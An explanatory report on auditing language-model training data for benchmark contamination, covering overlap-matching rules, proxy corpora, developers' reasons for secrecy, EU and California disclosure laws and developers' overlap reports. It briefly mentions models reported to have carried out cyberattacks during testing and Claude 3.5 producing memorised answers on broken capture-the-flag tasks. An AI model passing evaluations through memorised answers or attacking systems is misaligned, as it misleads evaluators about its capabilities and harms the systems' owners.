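# Access to training data for contamination audits: developer cooperation and public corpora as proxies

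## What does a contamination audit need to see?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and in the process becomes able to answer questions, solve problems and write code. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close equivalents, in the data that the developer (the company or group that built the model) used to train it. In a contamination audit, an investigator tries to find out whether a model's training data is contaminated. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, prefer the more neutral term "train-test overlap", partly because some overlap is harmless, though knowing about it still helps readers interpret a score.

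Evaluators use a model's score on a thousand benchmark questions to estimate how it would do on other questions of the same kind. If the model trained on those thousand questions, it may be reproducing remembered answers, which makes the estimate unreliable. Machine-learning researchers used to guard against this by having one person specify both the training set and the test set and keep them apart. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the developer now chooses the training data, often without releasing it, and someone else writes the test and often publishes it.

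They cite GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as a case where this went wrong. It solved ten out of ten pre-2021 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, but none of the more recent ones. The comparison comes from a social media post and uses a tiny sample. The newer problems may also have been harder, though a fall from 100% to zero is hard to explain unless the model had memorized the older ones. Controlled experiments give firmer evidence. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch twice, once on an ordinary corpus and once on the same corpus with test items added. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the added items clearly raised performance on every task.

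### How test items reach the training data

The most obvious route into training data is publication. Benchmark authors post their questions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and developers collect those pages along with the rest of the web. Other pages also copy the questions, and taking down the original would not remove those copies. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, searched public web text for the items of 24 benchmarks and traced matches to a blog post that quoted a graduate-level science question, a research paper that printed a sample item, and a new dataset built from an old one.

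Other benchmarks consist of material that was online before the benchmark existed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports this problem with PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. GPT-3's training data contained some of the web pages that PIQA's question writers had used, even though PIQA was released after OpenAI had assembled the data and the test's answers were kept hidden. An overlap test flagged 29% of the items, and GPT-3's score fell by 3 percentage points when those items were left out. The score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by a similar amount. Brown, Mann and colleagues therefore suspected that the flagged items were easier, but they could not prove it and marked the result with an asterisk.

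The last route Zhang and colleagues describe is the evaluation itself. To evaluate a closed model, an outsider sends the questions to the developer's servers through an API, the interface by which other programs use the model. The developer may store the questions and train a later model on them, which no search of the public web would reveal.

Some exposure to benchmark data is deliberate. OpenAI included the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, in GPT-4's training data. Developers generally consider this acceptable, but a model trained on those portions is no longer new to the task. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) therefore advises readers to treat the GSM8K score as falling between that of a model new to the task and that of a model tuned for it.

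### Which training data?

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns from bulk text, much of it web pages. Midtraining continues on a smaller, selected mix, such as one with more mathematics and code. Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant, using instruction data (example requests paired with good responses) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high ratings. The training corpus is the data from all these stages, and a test item can enter at any of them.

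OpenAI's audit of GPT-4 fell short because it searched the pretraining data for exam questions but not the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is part of post-training. OpenAI wrote that this second dataset was vastly smaller and unlikely to contain any particular question, but added, "However we did not check explicitly." The dataset's size is weaker evidence than it seems, because post-training data consists largely of questions with answers, as benchmarks do, so a document drawn from it is more likely to be a test item than a random web page is. Zhang and colleagues add that public reports often leave out the various training stages and that developers' internal records may be no better. A search of pretraining data alone can therefore show that an item was in the training corpus, but not that it was absent.

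### Measuring overlap

Nobody can read a whole training corpus, so auditors use software to search for shared strings of text. The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Zhang and colleagues illustrate different ways to measure overlap with a twelve-word sentence, which contains ten 3-grams. Suppose three of the ten occur in the training data. If any match counts, the sentence overlaps. As a proportion of 3-grams, the overlap is 3/10. As a proportion of words, it is 7/12, because the three matching 3-grams cover seven of the twelve words. Developers have chosen different measures.

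For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues counted a benchmark item as dirty if it shared a single n-gram with any training document, and as clean otherwise. They set n for each benchmark according to how long its items were, with a maximum of 13 words and a minimum of 8 except for some word puzzles, and ignored punctuation and capitals. They meant the rule to be strict, so that items that passed were very probably clean.

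To check GPT-4 for contamination, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the test items and the training data, then picked three random 50-character substrings from each item. It counted an item as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training data. If an item was shorter than 50 characters, the whole item had to appear.

According to Ravaut and colleagues, the rule for PaLM, a 2022 Google model, counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred somewhere in the training set.

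Xu and colleagues combine the 50-character substring with a proportion, which they call η (eta). Starting at each word of an item in turn, they take the next 50 characters, and look up every one of these substrings in the corpus:

η = (substrings that occur at least once in the corpus) ÷ (all substrings of the item)

An item is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty from 80% upwards.

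A question of about fifty words yields some 40 substrings. If 34 of them occur in the corpus, η is 34/40 = 0.85 and the item is dirty. If 20 occur, η is 20/40 = 0.5 and the item is suspicious. The other rules give the same result for the first item but different results for the second. Eight English words are roughly 50 characters, so the half-matching item would count as clean under PaLM's threshold. GPT-4's rule would flag it about seven times in eight, missing it only when all three random substrings fall in the unmatched half. If the matching half is one continuous passage, it contains a run of 13 words, so the item is dirty under GPT-3's rule. A contamination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to calculate it, and rates from two developers are hard to compare.

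### Innocent matches and missed copies

A match need not mean that a test question leaked. Zhang and colleagues found that questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, overlapped with a public corpus through the stem "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". Those fourteen words are enough for a shared 13-gram, and any practice book might contain them. Such stems may help explain why GPT-4 did worse on the LSAT questions that OpenAI's search flagged, when remembered answers would have made it do better. The search flagged 39% of the questions, and GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged ones right, against 84% of the rest. Very short questions can also produce false matches. Xu and colleagues matched a commonsense item, "Where do you buy vegetables?", to a web page of unrelated lines of dialogue.

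One remedy is to discount common phrases. When OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data, it ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten training documents, because most of these were stock expressions or legal boilerplate. But this rule would also miss a test question that appeared in more than ten documents.

Errors in the other direction, where the audit misses a copy, are harder to notice. If the corpus holds a copy of the same fifty-word question with one word changed near the middle, about nine of the 40 substrings include that word and fail to match, assuming words of average length. η drops from 1 to 31/40, or 0.78, and the item is classed as only suspicious. Four changed words, evenly spaced, break about 36 substrings and reduce η to 0.1. The item is then classed as clean, even though a reader would easily recognise the question.

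String matching cannot detect a test item that has been fully paraphrased. For example, a benchmark might ask: "A baker sells 24 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day?" A training document might contain: "Before noon a shop sold two dozen loaves; after noon its sales fell by half. What was the day's total?" The answer to both is 36, and a model trained on the second question has in effect been trained on the first. A training item that poses the same problem as a test item in different words is a semantic duplicate. Translating a test item has the same effect as paraphrasing it.

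*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-step method for catching such copies. The first step converts test and training items into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and retrieves the nearest training items for each test item. A strong language model then judges whether any of these is too close to the test item. Ravaut and colleagues report that this tagged contaminated items significantly better than earlier methods. However, the method relies on a model's judgement instead of an exact rule, and it still requires the training text. An auditor who receives only a list of string matches from the developer cannot look for semantic duplicates.

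### The question without its answer

Overlaps also differ in how much they reveal about a test item. Ravaut and colleagues distinguish question-only overlap from question-and-answer overlap. A model that has seen a question with its correct answer can recite the answer, while seeing only the question makes it familiar with the item, and seeing only background reading perhaps helps even less. Brown and colleagues flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, then inspected matches by hand. In every case they examined, the training data contained the source passage but none of the questions or answers. Since the test supplies the passage anyway, they did not consider this an unfair advantage.

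Most searches cannot show by themselves whether a corpus contains a question together with its answer or only the question. OpenAI matched only the question or its context and ignored the answer. Xu and colleagues did the same, because an answer may be a single number or a multiple-choice option, which is too short to identify anything. Searching for the answer separately doesn't help, since a corpus may contain the question on one page and the same number on many others. The auditor must open the matching document to see whether the question and answer appear together.

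Xu and colleagues did this for their dirty items, using a language model to sort the results. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text reaching to 2022, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own form, and 10.9% appeared with no correct answer. In a single unfiltered web crawl from January 2025, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. The sorting model read only about 400 characters on either side of a match, so it would have missed an answer key further down the page, and the shares with no correct answer may be somewhat high. Some matches do lack a correct answer, though. Most of the GSM8K matches, for example, came from a dataset that pairs the original questions with deliberately faulty solutions, from which a model would learn the wrong answer.

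Test questions may help a model even if they appear in its training data without answers. Jiang and colleagues added only the test texts to one version of their corpus, and added the texts with the evaluation prompt and correct answers to another. Auditors don't control what went into the corpus, so they need to count the two kinds of overlap separately.

### Three sources of evidence

An investigator needs the training corpus to do everything described so far: search the data from each training stage, open the matching documents, check them for answers and compare meanings. If the model is closed, only its developer has that corpus.

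An outsider can instead search a proxy corpus, a public text collection that stands in for the closed one. Many such collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A match shows that a developer could have collected the item, but not that the developer did so and kept it after filtering. The lack of a match does not rule out contamination either, since the closed corpus may include text that never appeared on the public web. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that some of GPT-4's pretraining data came from third-party providers, as Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) note in *Dolma*.

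The investigator can instead test the model's behaviour and infer from its outputs or probabilities what it was trained on. The comparison of old and new Codeforces problems was a test of this kind. Another is to prompt the model with the start of a test item and check whether it supplies the rest. Yang and colleagues caution that a model may complete an item without having trained on it, and that a model trained on reworded copies will not complete the original. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that string matching has serious faults, but still judge behavioural tests to be far more limited than a search through the data.

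## Why are frontier training corpora closed, and do disclosure laws open them?

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published a table of the training mix. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60% of the mix, pages linked from Reddit 22%, two book collections 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3% (the shares are rounded). OpenAI identified the book collections only as Books1 and Books2, so nobody could have rebuilt the corpus from the table, but an auditor knew where most of it came from.

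Three years later, in its report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the pretraining data only as a mix of public and licensed material. It withheld further details about the data, along with the model's size and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI treated disclosure to selected outsiders as a separate decision, and said it planned to give further technical details to some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

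Other developers have become less open too. Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and Google released its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The most systematic record is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Twenty of the indicators concern training data, including its sources, its size and whether any third party has direct access to it. The average total score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that companies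 tended to score poorly both on how they acquire data and on what it contains.

Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI, one of the two lowest scorers. They also gathered the information themselves for six companies, whereas the 2024 edition relied on reports that companies submitted. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, revealed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training but withheld the figure in 2025.

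### Reasons for secrecy

A developer can open its corpus by publishing the data for anyone to download, or by letting an auditor search the data in confidence and report only the results. A good reason not to publish the data may not justify refusing a confidential search.

Developers openly cite competition as a reason to keep training data closed. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told a court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, it added that developers spend significant time and money finding high-quality data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). xAI had a legal interest in making this argument, but executives have said much the same outside court. The head of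 the image-editing firm Photoroom said, "It would be a dream come true to see my competitors' datasets," in Fast Company's *The EU's AI Act raises questions about data transparency and trade secrets* (2024).

The index gives some indirect support to the idea that developers withhold training data because they consider it valuable. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their flagship models, yet they averaged only 30 points. Companies that release a model but disclose so little about how they built it may well think the data is worth guarding, though fear of lawsuits would produce the same pattern. IBM and AI21 Labs also release their models and averaged 81, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, both sell mainly to other companies and may have less to lose from disclosure than a developer competing to build the most capable model.

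Competition justifies keeping the sources and proportions of a training mix from rivals. It is a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, because information can remain a trade secret when its owner shares it on those terms. The remaining risk is that the auditor leaks the information or later works for a rival.

Copyright liability gives developers another motive. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that lawsuits have rewarded opacity. Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Authors and publishers could search a published corpus for their own work. This explains a developer's secrecy but doesn't justify it, because a developer that used the works lawfully might have to pay some legal fees after disclosure, while secrecy about unlawful use keeps the owners from a remedy.

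A better copyright argument against publication is that posting the corpus would hand out copies of every book and article in it, and a developer might have the right to train on a text but not to redistribute it. Neither argument rules out a confidential search, since the auditor need not take any copies away. A developer's lawyers might still worry that the auditor's notes would become evidence in the next lawsuit. They might therefore allow searches only for benchmark items, which would hardly hinder a contamination audit.

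Licence terms raise a similar problem for part of the corpus. Developers buy text from news publishers and online platforms, and Wan and colleagues note that outsiders know little about the contracts. A publisher that sells its archive has an obvious reason to forbid the buyer from posting it online. The contracts may also forbid outside auditors from searching it, but outsiders cannot read them and so could not check a developer's claim that they do. This objection doesn't apply to text from the open web, and developers could write an audit clause into future contracts.

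Personal data is a strong reason against publishing everything. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that OpenAI lists information from its users among its data sources, and few users would expect to find their conversations in a public download. Scraped web pages can also contain home addresses, or passwords and access keys posted by mistake. Publishing these in one searchable file would make them easier to exploit. The argument is weaker for pages from Common Crawl, which anyone can already download. Filters can remove some of this material, but not all of it.

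An auditor looking for test questions has little need to see any of this, because the search can run automatically and return counts. The auditor has to open documents to check whether an answer accompanies a question, but only those that match a benchmark item.

Secrecy can also hide harm to the people in the data. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) cites the child sexual abuse material that researchers found in a widely used image dataset. The public learned of it only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. But anyone could also obtain the dataset, so the case supports letting outsiders inspect training data more clearly than it supports publishing it.

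Security is harder to assess as a reason for secrecy, because OpenAI cited "safety implications" for GPT-4 without explaining how describing the data would add to the danger. Disclosure could add to it in at least two ways. A full corpus would help someone build a capable model without the original developer's safeguards. Even without the corpus, a detailed list of the websites a developer relies on would show an attacker where to plant text for the next model to learn. Neither risk is a strong reason to refuse an auditor's search on the developer's own machines, though each extra person with access adds some risk of theft.

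Some developers may be unable to describe their data accurately. Zhang and colleagues warned that internal records may be no better than public ones. This is plausible because, according to Orr, teams assemble datasets through improvised decisions and afterwards write the documentation as if the process had been orderly. A developer with poor records has good reason to keep its public statement vague, especially if a regulator can fine it for a false one. Poor records make an audit harder but also more useful, because the auditor would search the files directly.

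Developers may also prefer that nobody examine their benchmark scores too closely. No direct evidence shows this motive, but the other reasons don't explain well why developers leave out data on test overlap. Companies tend to report their models' scores on capability tests, yet Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with those tests. An overlap percentage for each benchmark contains no copyrighted text or personal data and would tell a rival very little. Developers might simply think the calculation isn't worth the trouble. If they do want to avoid scrutiny, they have as much reason to refuse confidential access as to refuse publication, but that motive doesn't justify either refusal.

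### The European Union's training-data summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors, to publish a summary of their training content using a European Commission template. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed", in the Commission's words, quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and prepare documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The law thus already distinguishes between what the public receives and what a regulator can see in private.

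Developers of openly licensed models must also provide the summary, although some are exempt from part of the documentation requirements, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

During that year the largest developers published almost nothing. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) presented a method for grading the summaries and results for five of them. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI project, which earned top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that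 followed the template, though some companies had included a paragraph or two about data in other documentation.

Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. They also argued that if small teams could write an adequate summary, well-funded developers could too. This rebuts the complaint that the work is too burdensome, but it doesn't address the concerns about competition and copyright, which matter less to an open-source project than to a company with a valuable product and several lawsuits.

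Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and order corrections. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's access to the market.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer who has represented model providers before the office, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set concerned safety and security. The other went to companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks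 with the AI Office. It required them to supply a summary and explain how they comply with copyright rules.

Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received questions on copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about twenty did, and that about ten received questions on safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures fit the Commission's total of more than 30 for both subjects, reported in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), so Mondaq probably mistook that total for the number of companies questioned on copyright and training data. More than twenty summaries may have been missing, because a company that was talking to the AI Office could have avoided a request without publishing one.

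Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were linked to cyberattacks that their models had carried out during testing. Receiving a request therefore does not show that a company lacked a training summary. On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies and that a request does not establish a breach.

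The AI Office can request any information needed to show compliance with the Act, and if a reply is inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself. But the Act's data duties concern copyright and the public summary, not contamination. The Office might still have grounds to ask whether the training data included test questions, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for serious risks, and training on the test questions could make the results misleading. Even then, the request would concern the evaluation, and the developer could answer it without giving anyone the corpus.

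### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites before they release a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, to the state's residents. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or open models.

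The law requires developers to disclose information on twelve topics, which Popular AI describes in detail. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and state what kinds of data the sets contain and roughly how many data points. They must say whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also report whether and why they cleaned or processed the data, when they collected it and first used it, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

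AB 2013 contains no penalties. A California legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition, and the state's Justice Department has requested money for that work. OpenAI and Anthropic are complying, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*. This is notable because the news organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, though a company can publish a summary without making it useful.

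### Running an overlap test on a summary

OpenAI's California summary gives an auditor little detail. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems under broad headings: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives about 2018 as the start of collection.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one OpenAI model trained on a particular fifty-word test question. The auditor cannot identify that model's corpus, because the summary covers OpenAI's systems together. The auditor can cut the question into its 40 or so overlapping substrings, but has no corpus to search for them. The overlap score η depends on how many of the substrings occur in the corpus, so the auditor cannot compute it. Checking whether the correct answer appeared beside the question also requires the training text, as does comparing meanings,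 which might catch a paraphrase.

The summary is still of some use for planning an audit. OpenAI has collected data since about 2018, so it could have picked up any benchmark posted online after that. A search of the public web would miss the data OpenAI gets through partnerships. Test questions may have entered the corpus through user data from earlier evaluations, and synthetic data may contain reworded test items that no string search would find. An auditor who found nothing in public text would therefore know where else copies might be, but couldn't search those sources.

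A summary that named a public dataset and the exact version used would help more, because an auditor could download that version and run the whole test on it. A match there would be much stronger evidence than a match in some other web collection. The auditor still would not know whether the developer had filtered the item out before training, and could not search any private data. The summary's usefulness to an auditor therefore depends on how much of the corpus others have already published.

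### The challenge in *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It objects that AB 2013 compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation.

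The outcome of xAI's challenge depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. California argues that the summaries are factual statements about a product and so call for a more lenient test. It says the information helps people compare systems and judge where a system's biases or limits might come from. The state also says that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

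On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it would probably win. He ruled only on emergency relief, and the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the court did not hold that AB 2013 is constitutional.

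xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's own recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had doubts about the state's position too: Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Its ruling will determine only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and in the meantime the duty to publish stands.

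The trade-secret objection is strongest against detailed summaries. xAI has itself posted a summary that names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material, which a rival could have guessed. A list of particular sources, with the amount taken from each, would reveal more to rivals but would also be more useful to an auditor. California defends the law by stressing that the summaries are general. That argument may help it win the case, but it would leave auditors with summaries much like OpenAI's.

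The case could still matter for future audits. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who filed a brief supporting California, warn that a free-speech victory for xAI would give companies a way to attack every state law on AI transparency. A law that required developers to publish their overlap figures would presumably face the same challenge. A law that gave an auditor confidential access might fare better, since the developer would not have to tell the public anything. But the developer could still claim that the state was forcing it to share trade secrets.

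### What the laws are for

The supporters' main arguments have little to do with benchmarks. Copyright holders want to find out whether developers used their work, so they can object or ask for payment. Privacy regulators want to know whether developers trained a model on sensitive information. Whitmer and Rashkovich make a broader case for public accountability and compare the summaries to ingredient labels, which food manufacturers also resisted. They argue that millions of people rely on these systems, and that companies using AI to screen job applicants cannot judge their own legal exposure without knowing something about the data.

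A summary may be enough for some of these purposes. For example, a newspaper can act on finding its own name in a list of sources. But a summary doesn't help an illustrator looking for one drawing, as Popular AI points out, because AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A contamination auditor has the same problem, because an audit also requires finding a particular item.

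Orr argues that the laws focus on the wrong thing, because even a complete list of contents would not explain why a developer included some data and left other data out. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or decide which to fetch first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr wants developers to disclose how and why they made these decisions.

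Asking developers how they selected their training data is reasonable if the concern is whose writing shapes a model. A contamination audit depends far more on the contents of the corpus, because an auditor who finds a test item there does not need to know why the crawler fetched the page. The main exception is decontamination. If a developer says it removed test questions but does not publish its matching rule, nobody can tell whether it removed reworded copies or only exact ones. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned the data and for what purpose, but they could apparently comply without giving the rule.

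## What do developers report about contamination, and can it be checked?

Neither the EU's summary nor California's requires a developer to say how far its training data overlaps with the tests whose scores it reports. Some developers have published overlap figures anyway, and others have described how they removed test questions before training. Outsiders cannot repeat the searches behind either kind of report, so a report's value depends on what data the developer searched, which rule it used to identify overlap and how much it disclosed.

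### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

OpenAI tried to filter benchmark questions out of GPT-3's data before training, but a bug in the filter let several benchmarks through, as Sainz, Campos and colleagues recount in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023). OpenAI considered retraining too expensive, so it measured the remaining overlap and compared GPT-3's scores with and without the overlapping questions. GPT-3 had no post-training stage, so a search of the pretraining data covered all of its training data.

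The GPT-4 report covered less. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI gave results on eight public test sets but overlap figures for only six, and it searched only the pretraining data for overlap. It removed the flagged items and rescored the model on the rest. OpenAI also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks written by many researchers, had accidentally entered the training data, so it reported no BIG-bench score.

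In 2023, Meta checked Llama 2 for contamination by counting contaminated tokens instead of looking for a single match. A token was contaminated if it was in a run of more than ten tokens that also appeared in the training data, allowing for small differences. Meta called an item dirty if at least 80% of its tokens were contaminated. Researchers later used Meta's figures to check how well a proxy corpus works.

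Meta changed the method for Llama 3.1 in 2024. It marked an item as contaminated if a large enough share of its tokens fell inside 8-grams that also occurred in the pretraining data, with a separate threshold for each benchmark. Meta estimated the performance gain from contamination as the difference between the model's score on the whole benchmark and its score on the clean items alone. It then chose the threshold that produced the largest significant gain across the three model sizes.

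Suppose a model gets 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions right. An 80% threshold flags 100 questions, all of which the model got right. It therefore got 600 of the 900 clean questions right, or 66.7%, so the estimated gain is 3.3 points. A 30% threshold flags 400 questions, of which the model got 290 right. The clean score is then 410 out of 600, or 68.3%, and the estimated gain falls to 1.7 points because the looser threshold flags 300 ordinary questions along with the memorised ones. Meta's method would select the 80% threshold because it gives the larger estimated gain.

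A developer free to pick any threshold might prefer 30%, which halves the apparent benefit from contamination. Meta's rule works against the company's own interest, which makes the results easier to believe. The rule may even overstate the gain, since the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large. Its drawback is that the share of contaminated items can't be compared across benchmarks.

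Meta published contamination figures for 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and PIQA. The list omits MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and HumanEval, a programming test. Like OpenAI, Meta searched only the pretraining data.

### GPT-4 and Codeforces

Zhang and colleagues write that OpenAI had claimed GPT-4's Codeforces results were free of contamination before a social media post reported that the model solved ten out of ten older problems and none of the newer ones.

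Luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the newer set also had ten problems, and GPT-4 was equally likely to solve old and new ones, the chance that all ten successes would be among the old problems is about 1 in 185,000. The remaining explanations are memorisation and a difference in difficulty, and memorisation is more likely.

The comparison proves much less about OpenAI's overlap check. OpenAI may have tested GPT-4 on other problems, and its claim about those could still be true. Or the training data may have contained copies that differed enough to escape a 50-character match. The copies could also have been in the post-training data, which OpenAI did not search. And no one can tell from twenty or so problems how many others GPT-4 had memorised, let alone whether its scores on other benchmarks were inflated.

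Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap statistics would have made the problem clear from the start. GPT-4 is an awkward example for this argument, because OpenAI published an overlap analysis and still called the Codeforces results clean, a claim readers had no way to test.

Their example from Anthropic fits the argument better. In early 2025, Anthropic announced a large improvement in its models' ability to solve capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises with a hidden string to find. The research group Transluce found that Claude 3.5 could "solve" broken versions of these tasks by producing memorised answers. Anthropic had published no overlap analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so readers had no warning.

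### A survey of 30 developers

Zhang and colleagues examined one flagship model from each of 30 developers to find out how common such analyses are. They took each developer's latest model with published benchmark results as of 1 September 2024, read the papers, technical reports and company web pages about it, and searched them for terms such as "contamination", "overlap" and "gram".

A developer scored 1 if its training data was public, because anyone could then measure the data's overlap with benchmarks. It also scored 1 if it reported the overlap for the benchmarks it used, in meaningful detail and with a clear description of the method. Filtering a benchmark out of the data before training counted as reporting zero overlap. All other developers scored 0.

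Nine developers passed. Four of them, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), EleutherAI, Together AI and the BigCode project, had published their training data. The other five, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and the business-software company Writer, had published an analysis or an account of their filtering.

The 21 that failed included Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Google had discussed overlap for Gemini 1.5 Pro but described its method in too little detail, and the other 20 had published no analysis. These 20 included IBM, which ranked first in the transparency index a year later, so a developer can disclose a great deal about other matters without reporting overlap.

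Zhang and colleagues set a low standard for passing. They did not judge developers' methods, which they considered inconsistent, opaque and often incomplete. OpenAI passed even though it gave no figures for two of its eight test sets and did not search its post-training data.

The researchers also wrote to every developer that had scored 0, and three of the nine passed only because they supplied new information in reply. Writer, which did the most, ran the researchers' script over its pretraining and instruction data for 27 test sets and reported some overlap with 13 of them, including MATH and HumanEval.

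Alibaba included an overlap analysis in its technical report on Qwen2. Its filter uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Alibaba removed a training text if this series had at least 13 tokens and was at least 60% as long as the shorter of the two texts. If a copy of a 50-token question has four tokens changed, the shared series has 46 tokens, well above the 30 needed, so the filter removes the copy. A search for unbroken 50-character strings would find little of it. But the filter could also remove uncontaminated text, because a long document shares many common words with any question, and some may appear in the same order by accident.

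Apple told the researchers which 12 of its 24 benchmarks it had filtered out of its training data. It removed documents that shared a run of 4 to 13 tokens with a test item, but ignored common phrases, using a cutoff of 1,000 occurrences. GPT-3's filter used a cutoff of ten documents, so Apple would catch many widely copied test questions that OpenAI missed.

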